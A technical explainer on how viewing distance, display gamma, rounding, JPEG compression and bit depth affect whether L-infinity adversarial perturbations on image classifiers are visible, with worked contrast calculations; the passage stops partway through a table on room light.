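# How viewing distance, display gamma, bit depth and image enlargement change the visibility of adversarial perturbations

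## What a pixel budget states and what it leaves out

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the numbers in an image file that makes the classifier pick the wrong class, while a person looking at a picture of a dog still sees a dog. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added what their caption calls "an imperceptibly small vector" to a photograph of a panda, and a network then misclassified it.

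Researchers still call adversarial perturbations "imperceptible", and they usually support the claim with a limit on how much the pixel values may change. But what a viewer sees also depends on the screen and the viewing distance, so the same file can look speckled in one setup and clean in another.

### The budget

A digital image is an array of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and an ordinary 8-bit file stores each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, called a code value. The sRGB standard defines how much light each code value represents on an ordinary screen. Three equal values make a grey, from black (0, 0, 0) through mid-grey (128, 128, 128) to white (255, 255, 255). A 32 × 32 pixel image contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 code values, and a 224 × 224 image contains 150,528.

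To measure a perturbation, researchers mostly compare the altered image with the original value by value and keep only the largest difference. Mathematicians call this the L-infinity norm of the perturbation. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the ceiling on it:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here xᵢ is the i-th colour value of the original and x′ᵢ is the same value after the attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the adversary cannot modify any individual pixel by more than ε. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) specify in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the limit applies to each colour separately. One pixel may therefore gain red and lose green at the same time. The usual notation, 8/255, means eight code values and comes from software that rescales code values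 to run from 0 to 1. Under that budget, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A value of 250 may fall to 242 but can rise only to 255, the top of the scale.

The definition doesn't limit how many values an attacker can change, so all 3,072 can change at once. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues changes practically all of them, shifting each by the full ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error.

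Two perturbation budgets have become standard, ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of 32-by-32 thumbnails, and ε = 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that classifiers usually take in at 224 by 224. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) chose these values for *RobustBench*, a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under attack. Both are still in use. The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 uses 8/255 as its reference and flags the few entries that use 0.031 (about 7.9/255); its leading classifier is 73.71% accurate under attack. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, treat 8/255 as the standard evaluation budget on CIFAR-10, and *Frame the adversary* (2026) uses 4/255 for 224-by-224 ImageNet pictures and 8/255 for CIFAR-100. Criticism of testing at one fixed budget, such as that in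 *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), concerns how well the test measures a classifier, not whether people can see the perturbation.

Neither number is based on measurements of what people can see. Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the picture's true label should stay the same. Carlini and colleagues describe the same reasoning, that a small enough change does not alter the true class and so should not alter the classifier's answer. Keeping the true label is a much weaker condition than invisibility. A photograph of a dog covered in obvious speckle is still a photograph of a dog, and Veerabadran and colleagues explicitly state that the limit does not prevent people from detecting the change. The two conditions are still easy to confuse. A few lines after explaining their thresholds by the true label, Croce and colleagues write that blur,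 noise and other common corruptions, "unlike" adversarial perturbations, "are not imperceptible".

The panda's perturbation was one code value, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The CIFAR-10 budget is eight times that, so the panda doesn't establish whether perturbations at today's budgets are visible. Researchers seem to measure perturbations by norms more out of convention than because of evidence about vision. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used L-infinity or a related norm. Of those 27, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, half used it because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

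Even on a single screen, perturbations with equal budgets can differ in visibility, because the largest difference doesn't show how the changes are arranged in the picture. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), a test of a defence for image classifiers, shows two perturbations with an L-infinity size of 16. The one on a koala is larger by Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), yet the one on a view of the Alps is easier to spot. With a photograph of a cat, the participants of Sen and colleagues noticed a change to a central block of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 12 code values, but needed 35 when the block was 8 by 12. Conversely, a slight rotation can leave a picture looking the same while changing some values by at least 87% of the full range. This is one reason Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability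 of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that closeness in such norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) also acknowledged that no distance metric perfectly measures how similar images look to a person, and left the search for a better one to others.

### From the file to the eye

In these tests the classifier receives the array of numbers directly, so ε is an exact limit on how much its input can change. A person sees the image only after several intermediate steps, including display on a screen.

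| Step | What it changes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | The size of the perturbation in code values; fractions of a code value disappear or grow to a whole one | The bit depth of the file |
| Conversion to light | Code values become luminances, and the perturbation becomes a contrast | The display gamma (the curve by which a screen turns code values into light), brightness, room light |
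| Enlargement | The number of screen pixels that show one image pixel | The software and its zoom setting |
| Visual angle | The number of pixels per degree of the field of view, and with it the fineness of the pattern | The size of a screen pixel and the viewing distance |
| Human threshold | The contrast that a viewer needs in order to notice anything | The viewer, the fineness of the pattern, the picture around it, the viewing time |

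Here, an image pixel is one element of the stored picture, and a screen pixel is one element of the display. The two coincide when software shows a picture at its original size. At fourfold enlargement, each image pixel covers a four-by-four block of screen pixels. Sharif and colleagues showed participants each thumbnail at original, double and fourfold size, so perturbations with the same ε appeared at three different sizes.

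Luminance is the amount of visible light that a surface sends towards the eye, measured in candelas per square metre. If a monitor's white measures 200 and its owner halves the brightness, white drops to 100 and every other luminance in the picture also halves, though the file has not changed.

The visibility of a pattern depends mostly on how far its luminances differ relative to their level. Michelson contrast measures this for stripes as the lightest luminance minus the darkest, divided by their sum. Stripes of 55 and 45 candelas per square metre have a contrast of 10/100, or 10%. Halving both luminances to 27.5 and 22.5 leaves the contrast at 10%. Room light reflecting off the screen lowers the contrast because it adds the same amount to both. With 10 extra candelas per square metre, the stripes become 65 and 55, and the contrast falls to 10/120, or about 8.3%.

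How fine a pattern looks depends on viewing distance. At 57 centimetres, one centimetre covers about one degree of the field of view, so ten pairs of light and dark stripes within that centimetre make 10 cycles per degree. From twice as far away, the same stripes make 20. The number of image pixels per degree also increases with distance. In the laboratory experiment of Veerabadran and colleagues, participants sat 61 centimetres from a picture that was 15.24 centimetres and 256 image pixels wide. It filled 14.2 degrees, so each degree contained about 18 image pixels.

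A detection threshold is the lowest contrast at which observers detect a pattern at a stated rate above chance. Suppose a person sees two grey patches and has to say which one has faint stripes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the stated rate is 75% and the person needs a contrast of 1% to reach it, then 1% is that person's threshold for those stripes. Sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, so it is 100 in this case and would be 10 for stripes that needed a contrast of 10%.

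The contrast sensitivity function plots sensitivity against cycles per degree. *IllusionPIN* (2017), a paper on PIN entry using a keypad that distant onlookers cannot read, describes the curve as a band-pass filter because people see stripes of middling width better than much broader or much finer ones. In its example, stripes at 30 cycles per degree need more contrast than stripes at 10 to appear equally clear. The phone's owner and the onlooker see different things in the same pixels only because the onlooker stands further away.

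The viewing conditions of a picture are the screen and its settings, the room light, the enlargement, the viewing distance, the viewing time, and whether the viewer has the original for comparison. Some studies record most of them. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), viewers sat in a room with controlled lighting and mid-grey walls and saw the original and altered pictures side by side on a 27-inch monitor, from a distance of about seven times the picture's height. Veerabadran and colleagues had similar control only in their first experiment. They ran the later ones online, where monitors and distances vary between raters, so they computed perturbations that still affect classifiers when the picture is shrunk, rotated or shifted. Contrast and the number of pixels per degree could still differ between raters.

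### A test pattern

Suppose every pixel in a uniform mid-grey image has a code value of 128. Adding 8 to the first column of pixels, subtracting 8 from the second, adding 8 to the third, and so on produces vertical stripes one image pixel wide, with code values of 136 and 120. Every pixel has changed by 8, the full CIFAR-10 budget, and neighbouring stripes differ by 16.

Each cycle of the pattern, one light stripe and one dark stripe, is two image pixels wide, so the number of cycles per degree is always half the number of image pixels per degree. In the laboratory set-up, 18 image pixels per degree give 9 cycles per degree. At a distance where 60 image pixels fit in a degree, the pattern has 30 cycles per degree, and at a third of that distance it has about 10. Contrast has to be calculated from luminances rather than from the code values in the file, because display gamma makes the light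 from a screen not proportional to those values. The 6.25% given by (136 − 120)/(136 + 120) is therefore not the contrast on the screen.

The test pattern also exposes a weakness in rules that predict visibility from code values alone. *GreedyFool* (2020), which presents an attack built around human vision, uses a formula for the smallest visible change that depends on the brightness of the surroundings. The threshold is 20 code values on black, 3 around mid-grey and 6 on white. This improves on a flat ε, since a change of 8 counts as visible on mid-grey but invisible on black. For the test pattern, the formula gives a threshold of about 3.2, well under 8, so the stripes should be visible. They may well be visible to someone sitting in front of the monitor, but from the other end of the room they blend into an even grey. The formula has no term for distance, so it gives 3.2 in both cases.

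Real perturbations differ from the striped test pattern in two ways, one of which can make them more visible and the other less. The stripes have a single spatial frequency, the highest that a row of pixels can hold, so they are among the first things to disappear as the viewer steps back. A real perturbation mixes many frequencies, and its broader blotches can stay visible after the fine grain has gone. The mix also varies with the design of the network under attack. Veerabadran and colleagues found more edge-like structure in perturbations against self-attention networks than in those against convolutional ones. The second difference is colour. The test pattern moves red, green and blue together, which gives the largest swing in luminance that the budget allows on that grey. An attack may instead raise one colour and lower another in the same pixel, so that part of the change in luminance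 cancels and a tint remains.

Visibility also depends on the picture, because detail hides changes, an effect known as masking. According to *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018), eyes are more sensitive to a change where neighbouring pixels are alike than where they vary a lot, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed should put the changes in the busy areas. The test pattern lies on flat grey, which has no detail to mask it, so it is easier to see than the same stripes would be over fur or gravel.

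## Check which pixel changes survive rounding

The test pattern consists of whole numbers, so an 8-bit file stores it exactly. Real attacks rarely work in whole numbers, because software first rescales the code values to decimals. The usual scale is 0 to 1, but *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) also lists −1 to 1 and −3 to 3. An attack then changes those decimals in small steps. One attack in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of how to trace generated images to their source, takes 30 steps, each a tenth of the budget. With a budget of 8/255, each step is 0.8 of a code value, and with 1/255 it is 0.1. The attack may therefore end on a value such as 128.3, which an 8-bit file cannot store.

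### One value at a time

Suppose the original pixel value is 128. The table gives the saved value under three common ways of converting the changed value to a whole number, with the surviving change in brackets.

| Computed change | Value before saving | Round to nearest | Truncate (drop the decimals) | Round up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 128.3 | 128 (0) | 128 (0) | 129 (+1) |
| +0.6 | 128.6 | 129 (+1) | 128 (0) | 129 (+1) |
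| +1.4 | 129.4 | 129 (+1) | 129 (+1) | 130 (+2) |
| −0.3 | 127.7 | 128 (0) | 127 (−1) | 128 (0) |

Rounding to the nearest whole number erases the change of 0.3. It raises 0.6 to 1, an increase of two thirds, and lowers 1.4 to 1, a decrease of more than a quarter, so those two changes become identical in the file. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026) points out that a stored value determines the original only to within half a step.

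Whether a pixel value exactly halfway between two integers rounds up or down depends on the rounding convention. The storage procedure in *Your Codec, Your Generator* (2026), a paper on image compression, rounds such values to the nearest even number. A change of +0.5 therefore disappears on a pixel of 128, because 128.5 rounds to 128, but becomes +1 on a pixel of 129, because 129.5 rounds to 130.

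Rounding to the nearest whole number cannot break a whole-number budget, because a change of at most 8 code values rounds to at most 8. It can break a budget written as a decimal, such as the 0.031 that a few RobustBench entries use. That budget is about 7.9 code values, so a full-size change becomes 8 in the file and slightly exceeds it.

### Could anyone save the panda?

Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 for the panda image, which they equate in the caption with "the smallest bit of an 8 bit image encoding" after the network's conversion to real numbers. The caption doesn't give the scale. If the scale runs from −1 to 1, one code value is 2/255 (0.0078), so 0.007 is about 0.9 of a code value, which fits their description. If it runs from 0 to 1, 0.007 is about 1.8 code values.

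Four years later Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, described the same perturbation as one that "cannot be saved in a standard png file that uses 8 bits", because it is smaller than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow is an author of both papers. The perturbation may be that small, since 0.9 is less than 1, but an 8-bit PNG can still hold it, slightly enlarged. The fast gradient sign method shifts every value by the same amount, and rounding turns a shift of 0.9 into 1, or 1.8 into 2 on the other scale. Truncation would lose part of the perturbation, because it drops the increases and keeps the decreases. The quoted claim would be correct for a perturbation of less than half a code value.

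### Why rounding can undo an attack

*What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020), the fullest study of the problem, reviews 25 papers on attacks from major computer vision conferences of 2019. In 88% of them, the attack produced arrays of decimals and never a valid image. The pictures printed in those papers had to be converted to valid images, so it is uncertain whether they still fool a classifier. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019), however, reports that many papers do measure from rounded images, though some don't mention it.

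*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* had already described a way to repair attacks weakened by rounding in 2016. The method computes the perturbation in decimals, rounds the pixel values, and, if the attack has weakened, adjusts one value at a time until it works again. This search never failed in the paper's experiments.

To estimate how much rounding removes, Bonnet and colleagues modelled a perturbation as a random direction, so the individual changes roughly follow a bell curve. Only changes larger than half a code value survive rounding. A 299 by 299 pixel colour picture has 268,203 values. If the root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change) is 0.2 code values, about 1.2% of the changes survive, or some 3,300. At a root-mean-square of 0.15, only about 230 survive. They calculated that rounding shrinks a perturbation on average when its root-mean-square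 is below about 0.28, and enlarges it above that.

Rounding adds about 1/12 to the average squared change, which raises a root-mean-square change of 8 code values to only 8.005. It therefore hardly affects how visible a perturbation at the CIFAR-10 budget is. For changes smaller than one code value, however, rounding determines whether the file contains any perturbation.

Their remedy chooses, for each value, between the whole number just below and the one just above. A change of +0.3 can become 0 or +1. The method first computes the gradient, which gives the direction and strength with which a small shift in each value moves the classifier's score for the true class. For each value it then picks the option that makes this sum smallest:

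(change after saving)² + λ × gradient × rounding error

The first term favours staying close to the original, and the second favours misleading the classifier. With λ at zero, every value rounds towards the original, so a perturbation that is everywhere below one code value disappears. With a very large λ, every value rounds in whichever direction hurts the classifier more. A search for the smallest λ that still gives a wrong answer took at most 18 runs of the network per picture.

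They tested the new quantisation on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. With the fast gradient sign method against ResNet-18, a standard network, plain rounding erased perturbations below half a code value and raised those above it to a full code value, which fooled the network on almost every picture. With the new quantisation, the success rate kept up with that of the unrounded attack, and at a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.4 code values it was 10 percentage points higher. Against the deeper ResNet-50, the success rate passed 90% at 0.5 code values, whereas the unrounded attack needed more than one.

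The paper also shows four pictures picked from the worst cases for distortion, each attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps while staying within a set distance of the original. The numbers below are root-mean-square changes in code values, followed by the network's answer. ResNet-50R is a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks.

| Picture | ResNet-50, rounded | ResNet-50, their quantisation | ResNet-50R, rounded | ResNet-50R, their quantisation |
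|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23, street sign | 0.32, doormat | 7.16, street sign | 6.91, doormat |
| Baseball | 0.31, baseball | 0.51, golf ball | 9.84, baseball | 9.68, golf ball |
| Zebra | 0.33, zebra | 0.42, spiral | 9.09, spiral | 8.79, spiral |
| School bus | 0.33, school bus | 0.45, trolley | 12.06, school bus | 11.82, trolley |

Ensuring that the attack on ResNet-50 still worked after rounding made the perturbation larger, but most values in each picture still didn't change. Each value that differs adds at least 1 to the sum of squares, so a root-mean-square of 0.32 means that at most 10% of the values differ. For the baseball, the root-mean-square is 0.51 and the limit is 26%.

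Rounding also undid three of the four perturbations against ResNet-50R, even though they were large. This is probably because the attack searched for the smallest perturbation that works, which leaves the picture barely on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, where even a tiny disturbance can push it back. The authors call the perturbations against ResNet-50 imperceptible and those against ResNet-50R perceptible, but this is their own judgment of the pictures. They tested no observers and stated no viewing conditions.

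Larger tests confirm that rounding weakens some attacks more than others. In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) saved the images produced by seven attacks and tested them on three ImageNet networks. The attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which minimises the change, succeeded on 25% to 34% of pictures after plain rounding without the repair step. PGD's success rate stayed near 96%. Its limit in this test, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, allowed changes of up to 76 code values, far larger than any rounding error.

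With truncation, the first attack still succeeded on 75% to 82% of images, much better than with rounding. This is probably because truncation turns a change of −0.3 into −1, as the table of single values shows, so it strengthens small decreases and loses only small increases. Many programming languages truncate by default when they convert a decimal to an integer, so two people who save the same attack can end up with quite different files if only one of them rounds first.

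Zhu and colleagues restore the success rate to 95–98% by using the gradient to choose whether each value is rounded up or down, much like the large-λ setting above, and then shifting some additional values by one. When they tested the saved images on networks other than the one attacked, their method gained only about one percentage point on average over ordinary rounding methods.

### JPEG rounds something else

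A PNG file keeps whole-number code values exactly, but JPEG does not. JPEG splits the picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result, as *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) explains. The divisors are larger for fine patterns, so rounding removes those first.

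In an 8-by-8 block of the test pattern, the strongest component of the stripes is the finest horizontal wave, with a strength of 58. At quality 50, common software uses the JPEG standard's example brightness table unaltered and so divides this strength by 61. The result, 0.95, rounds to 1, so the wave survives. For stripes of ±4, the result is 0.48, which rounds to 0, so the wave disappears from the file.

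*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found the same dependence on perturbation size with real attacks. Recompression often restored the correct answer when the perturbation was small, but failed as it grew. Attackers can also account for JPEG's rounding. *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2022) extends the authors' method to do this and adds a control on the largest change. They report no extra distortion, and the resulting files also challenge defences that rely on JPEG compression.

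### Bit depth: 8/255 and 8 code values

The bit depth of a file or screen is the number of bits (binary digits) it uses for each colour of a pixel. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels from black to full brightness.

| Bit depth | Levels | One step, as a share of the range | A budget of 8/255, in steps | A change of 8 steps, in 255ths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.39% | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.098% | 32.1 | 2.0 |
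| 12 | 4,096 | 0.024% | 128.5 | 0.5 |

A paper that works with deeper files needs to give the perturbation budget as a fraction of the range, such as 8/255, or give the bit depth alongside the number of code values. The fraction means the same thing at any depth, but each code value is a smaller step in a deeper file. If someone redraws the test pattern in a 12-bit file with stripes 8 code values above and below mid-grey, the perturbation is a sixteenth of its size in the 8-bit file.

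Files with more bits per colour also keep smaller changes. A change of 0.3 of an 8-bit code value is about 1.2 steps at 10 bits and 4.8 steps at 12, so it can survive rounding. Among the common formats Zhu and colleagues list, PNG stores 8 or 16 bits per colour, camera raw files typically store 12 or 14, and TIFF and OpenEXR can store decimals. Datasets for image classifiers mostly use the 8-bit formats.

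Higher bit depth helps a viewer only if the software, graphics card and screen all preserve the file's levels. A 10-bit image sent over an 8-bit connection is rounded again, which can erase the 0.3 change. An 8-bit file gains no detail from a 10-bit screen, because each step in the file equals about four of the screen's steps. How much light a step adds depends on the display gamma.

### Screens that imitate missing levels

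Some screens show fewer levels per colour than the image file stores. Many older, cheaper or faster LCD monitors have 6-bit panels, with 64 levels per colour, so neighbouring levels are about four code values apart. If such a panel ignored the last two bits, 128, 129, 130 and 131 would all look the same. Raising a pixel from 128 to 129 would then change nothing on screen, but lowering it from 128 to 127 would move it a whole level, four times the intended change.

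Most of these panels imitate the missing levels by dithering, which *Noise and Function* (2016) defines as adding noise to a signal before rounding to preserve information. Plain rounding turns 128.3 into 128, which erases a change of 0.3. Adding a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 before rounding gives 129 three times in ten and 128 otherwise, so the average over many pixels is still 128.3.

A panel can spread the levels over neighbouring pixels, successive frames, or both. On a 6-bit panel that uses frames, raising a pixel from 128 to 129 might mean showing the next level up in one frame out of four. The eye averages the frames, so the viewer sees about the right grey. But the screen briefly emits a change four times as large, and an attentive viewer may notice a faint flicker or grain that isn't in the file. That grain can mask a one-step perturbation. It also appears on the unperturbed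 picture, so seeing it doesn't show that the viewer has seen the attack.

*ColorVideoVDP* (2024) predicts how visible image and display faults are. The display faults it was built to cover include dithering, simulated at 6, 5 and 4 bits. *CAMBI* (2021) scores banding, the visible contours that coarse steps leave in smooth areas such as skies. It has to allow for dithering, which strongly affects how visible the bands are.

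Dithering also changes how a perturbation affects a classifier. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduced pictures to three levels, either by plain rounding or by Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. Accuracy under PGD was 80.1% with rounding and 87.8% with dithering. Much of that gap is unrelated to the attack, since accuracy on clean pictures was already 85.9% with rounding and 91.7% with dithering.

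### A check for any file

Anyone with the original and the attacked image can find out what survived:

1. Save the attacked image in the format that viewers will receive.
2. Close it, reload it from the disk, and load the original at the same size.
3. Convert both to a number type that allows negative values, then subtract. In the usual 8-bit type, 127 minus 128 comes out as 255.
4. Count the values that differ, note the largest difference, and tally how many changed by 1, by 2 and so on.
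5. Run the classifier on the reloaded file.

For the test pattern at 224 by 224 pixels, all 150,528 values should differ, each by exactly 8. If the largest difference is above the budget, that suggests a mistake or lossy compression. With JPEG, it helps to save the unaltered original at the same quality and subtract that too, because compression changes pixels even without an attack.

A count of zero means the two pictures are identical, so no viewer could tell them apart on any screen. Rounding can cause this, but so can a failed attack. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, keep the original picture whenever their attack finds no usable change. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* is a good model for reporting. It saves every attacked image as an 8-bit PNG, recomputes all its measurements from the stored files,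 and confirms that all 6,400 stay within their budgets.

The subtraction shows only which changes survive in the file. For the screen, the manufacturer's specification may list the panel's true bit depth, often as "6-bit + FRC" or "8-bit + FRC". FRC (frame rate control) is dithering over successive frames.

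## Convert pixel values to light

An 8-bit file that preserves the test pattern has columns with pixel values of 136 and 120, which are 8 above and 8 below 128. The contrast between these columns on the screen depends on the display gamma. The same change of 8 in pixel value can produce a contrast of more than 50% in a shadow and less than 8% in a bright sky.

### The sRGB formula

Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft proposed sRGB as a common colour standard for screens, printers and web pages. *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet* (Stokes, Anderson and colleagues, 1996) based it on the average computer monitor of the time. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1999) made it an international standard.

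To convert a grey, divide its code value by 255, which gives a number V between 0 and 1. The luminance L, as a share of the luminance of white, then follows from the formula that the web's standards body, the W3C, gives in its rules for colour on web pages:

L = V / 12.92, if V is at most 0.04045

L = ((V + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, if V is larger

The light stripes of the test pattern have a pixel value of 136, and 136/255 is 0.5333. Adding 0.055 and dividing by 1.055 gives 0.5577, and raising that to the power 2.4 gives 0.246, so the light stripes emit 24.6% as much light as white. The dark stripes, at 120, emit 18.8%. The contrast is (24.6 − 18.8)/(24.6 + 18.8), or about 13.5%, roughly twice the 6.25% calculated directly from the code values.

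The first line of the formula is linear and applies only to code values 0 to 10. Stokes and colleagues added the offset because a pure power curve is almost flat at zero, which makes it hard to convert back and forth in whole numbers. IEC's *Colour Management in Multimedia Systems* (1997), a draft of the standard, puts the join at 0.03928 instead of 0.04045, and some software may still do so. The choice makes no difference for 8-bit files, because both numbers fall between code values 10 and 11.

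The exponent in the sRGB formula is 2.4, but people commonly describe sRGB as "gamma 2.2". Both are right because the offset of 0.055 flattens the curve, which makes it close to a simple power of 2.2 overall.

The formula gives only shares of white. For actual luminances, the standard describes a reference screen in a reference room, and the International Color Consortium's *sRGB* lists the values:

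| Reference condition | Value |
|---|---|
| White | 80 cd/m² |
| Black | 0.2 cd/m² |
| Area immediately around the picture | 16 cd/m² |
| Surroundings beyond that | 4.1 cd/m² |
| Room light | 64 lux |

Few people work in a room this dim. Stokes and colleagues thought that a typical office or home had about 200 lux, with stray light on the screen equal to 5% of white. They still chose the dim room because allowing for that much stray light in an 8-bit file would have lost too much shadow detail. The 1997 draft puts stray light in the reference room at 1% of white, or 0.8 cd/m², but *How to interpret the sRGB color space*, a guide to the final standard, puts it at 0.2 cd/m².

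### The same change at three greys

The table shows the effect of raising and lowering the pixel value by 8 for a dark grey, a mid-grey and a light grey. The figures are for an 80 cd/m² screen in a completely dark room, with a black that emits no light.

| Grey | Stripes | Luminances (cd/m²) | Difference (cd/m²) | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 and 24 | 0.19 and 0.73 | 0.54 | 58% |
| 128 | 120 and 136 | 15.0 and 19.7 | 4.7 | 13.5% |
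| 240 | 232 and 248 | 64.6 and 75.1 | 10.5 | 7.5% |

The contrast is largest at the dark grey, even though the difference in light is largest at the light grey. With a gamma of 2.2, doubling a code value multiplies its luminance by about 4.6 but multiplies the light added by one more step by only about 2.3, so the added light is a smaller fraction of the total. For small changes, stripes d code values above and below a grey v have a contrast of about γ × d/v. For stripes 8 code values above and below mid-grey, that is 2.2 × 8/128, or 13.75%.

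Contrast predicts what people detect better than luminance difference does, because the eye adjusts its sensitivity to the surrounding light. A candle that lights up a dark room makes no visible difference in sunshine. Weber's law states that the smallest visible difference grows in proportion to luminance, so the contrast at threshold stays roughly constant. This holds over a wide range of light levels, but not in dim or very bright light. In *castleCSF*, a model of contrast sensitivity fitted to many earlier experiments, sensitivity rises with about the square root of luminance in dim light, follows Weber's law in the middle range, and falls in very bright light.

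Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, measured all three regions. Observers sat 91 centimetres from a specially built screen and picked the quarter of it that held a small patch of faint stripes, with as much time as they liked. The threshold was the contrast at which they chose correctly about 81% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The sensitivities that Wuerger and colleagues fitted to the results correspond to these thresholds, each for grey stripes of the width that people saw best at that light level:

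| Mean luminance (cd/m²) | Contrast threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12.8% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 2.2% |
| 200 | 2.0% |
| 2,000 | 2.7% |
| 7,000 | 3.9% |

The stripes around pixel value 16 have a mean luminance of about 0.46 cd/m², where the contrast threshold is roughly 4.3%, so their 58% contrast is about 13 times the threshold. The stripes around 128 have about 6 times their threshold contrast, and those around 240 just under 4 times. Because the eye is less sensitive to contrast in dim light, the three greys differ less in visibility than in contrast, but their order is the same. These multiples are useful only for comparing the greys, because one-pixel stripes are usually much finer than the width the eye sees best, and finer stripes have higher thresholds.

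On a very dim screen, stripes around pixel value 128 can become easier to see than stripes around 16. Wuerger and colleagues found that, at low light levels, the contrast threshold for their finest stripes rose as light fell, with a slope of about 0.45 on logarithmic scales. The stripes around 16 have 4.3 times the contrast of those around 128 but only about 1/38 of the light. At that slope, their threshold would be about 5 times as high, which slightly outweighs their higher contrast.

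At mid-grey, a change of one code value, the size of the panda's perturbation, makes stripes of 127 and 129 with a contrast of about 1.7%. That is just below the lowest threshold in the table, but the patches in that experiment were small and held only a few stripes. When Wuerger and colleagues enlarged the patches at 20 cd/m², thresholds fell steadily. The slopes they report imply that a patch with four times the area needs only about half to two thirds of the contrast to be visible. Broad stripes of one code value across a large flat area may therefore be just visible on a good screen.

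Because of the curve, a fine perturbation can also slightly lighten a dark area as a whole, even for a viewer too far away to see the pattern. When stripes are too fine to see, the eye averages their light, not their code values. Stripes of 8 and 24 have an average code value of 16, but their average luminance is almost 12% higher than that of a plain 16. At mid-grey, stripes with the same difference in code value raise the average luminance by only 0.5%.

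### Display gamma

Many screens follow a simple power law more closely than they follow the sRGB formula. If luminance is proportional to the code value raised to the power γ, the contrast between a high and a low code value is

(high^γ − low^γ) / (high^γ + low^γ) = tanh((γ/2) × ln(high/low))

In this equation, ln is the natural logarithm and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by (high × low)^(γ/2) turns the left side into the right. The screen's peak luminance cancels out, so the result depends only on the exponent and the ratio of the two code values. That ratio is 136/120 for the test pattern, 24/8 around the dark grey and 248/232 around the light grey.

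| Curve | Contrast around 16 | Around 128 | Around 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 1.8 | 76% | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Power of 2.2 | 84% | 13.7% | 7.3% |
| Power of 2.4 | 87% | 14.9% | 8.0% |
| sRGB formula | 58% | 13.5% | 7.5% |

Raising the exponent from 1.8 to 2.4 increases a perturbation's contrast at mid-grey by a third. The W3C lists exponents of 1.8 for ProPhoto RGB, which photographers use, about 2.2 for A98 RGB, and 2.4 for ultra-high-definition television. Software with colour management converts between these curves and the screen's, while other software sends the file's values to the screen unchanged. The IEC draft recommends that programs treat an image without a colour profile as sRGB, and files written by attack code often have no profile. Display P3, the wide-colour space that many phones and laptops now cover, uses the same curve as sRGB, so the contrast of greys is the same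 in both.

Individual screens vary too. Stokes and colleagues report that Hewlett-Packard tested many brands of monitor and found an average gamma of 2.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The test pattern has a contrast of 12.5% at a gamma of 2.0 and 14.9% at 2.4. Those monitors were cathode-ray tubes, and flat panels imitate the curve electronically, so the spread today may be different. Some computers of the period also applied their own correction. Stokes and colleagues put the Macintosh's overall gamma at about 1.57, which would have reduced the test pattern's contrast to 9.8%.

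The two curves disagree most for stripes around pixel value 16, where a power of 2.2 gives a contrast of 84% and the sRGB formula gives 58%. The difference matters little in practice because the power law also makes both stripes darker, so the two curves give nearly the same contrast once some room light falls on the screen.

### Room light

If the stripes have luminances a and b and reflected room light adds r to each, the contrast becomes

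(a − b) / (a + b + 2r)

For the stripes around pixel value 16, the lighter stripe (a) has 0.91% of the luminance of white and the darker stripe (b) has 0.24%. A reflection that adds 1% of white to both stripes lowers their contrast from 58% to 0.67/(1.16 + 2), or about 21%.

| Reflected light, as a share of white | Contrast around 16 | Around 128 | Around 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
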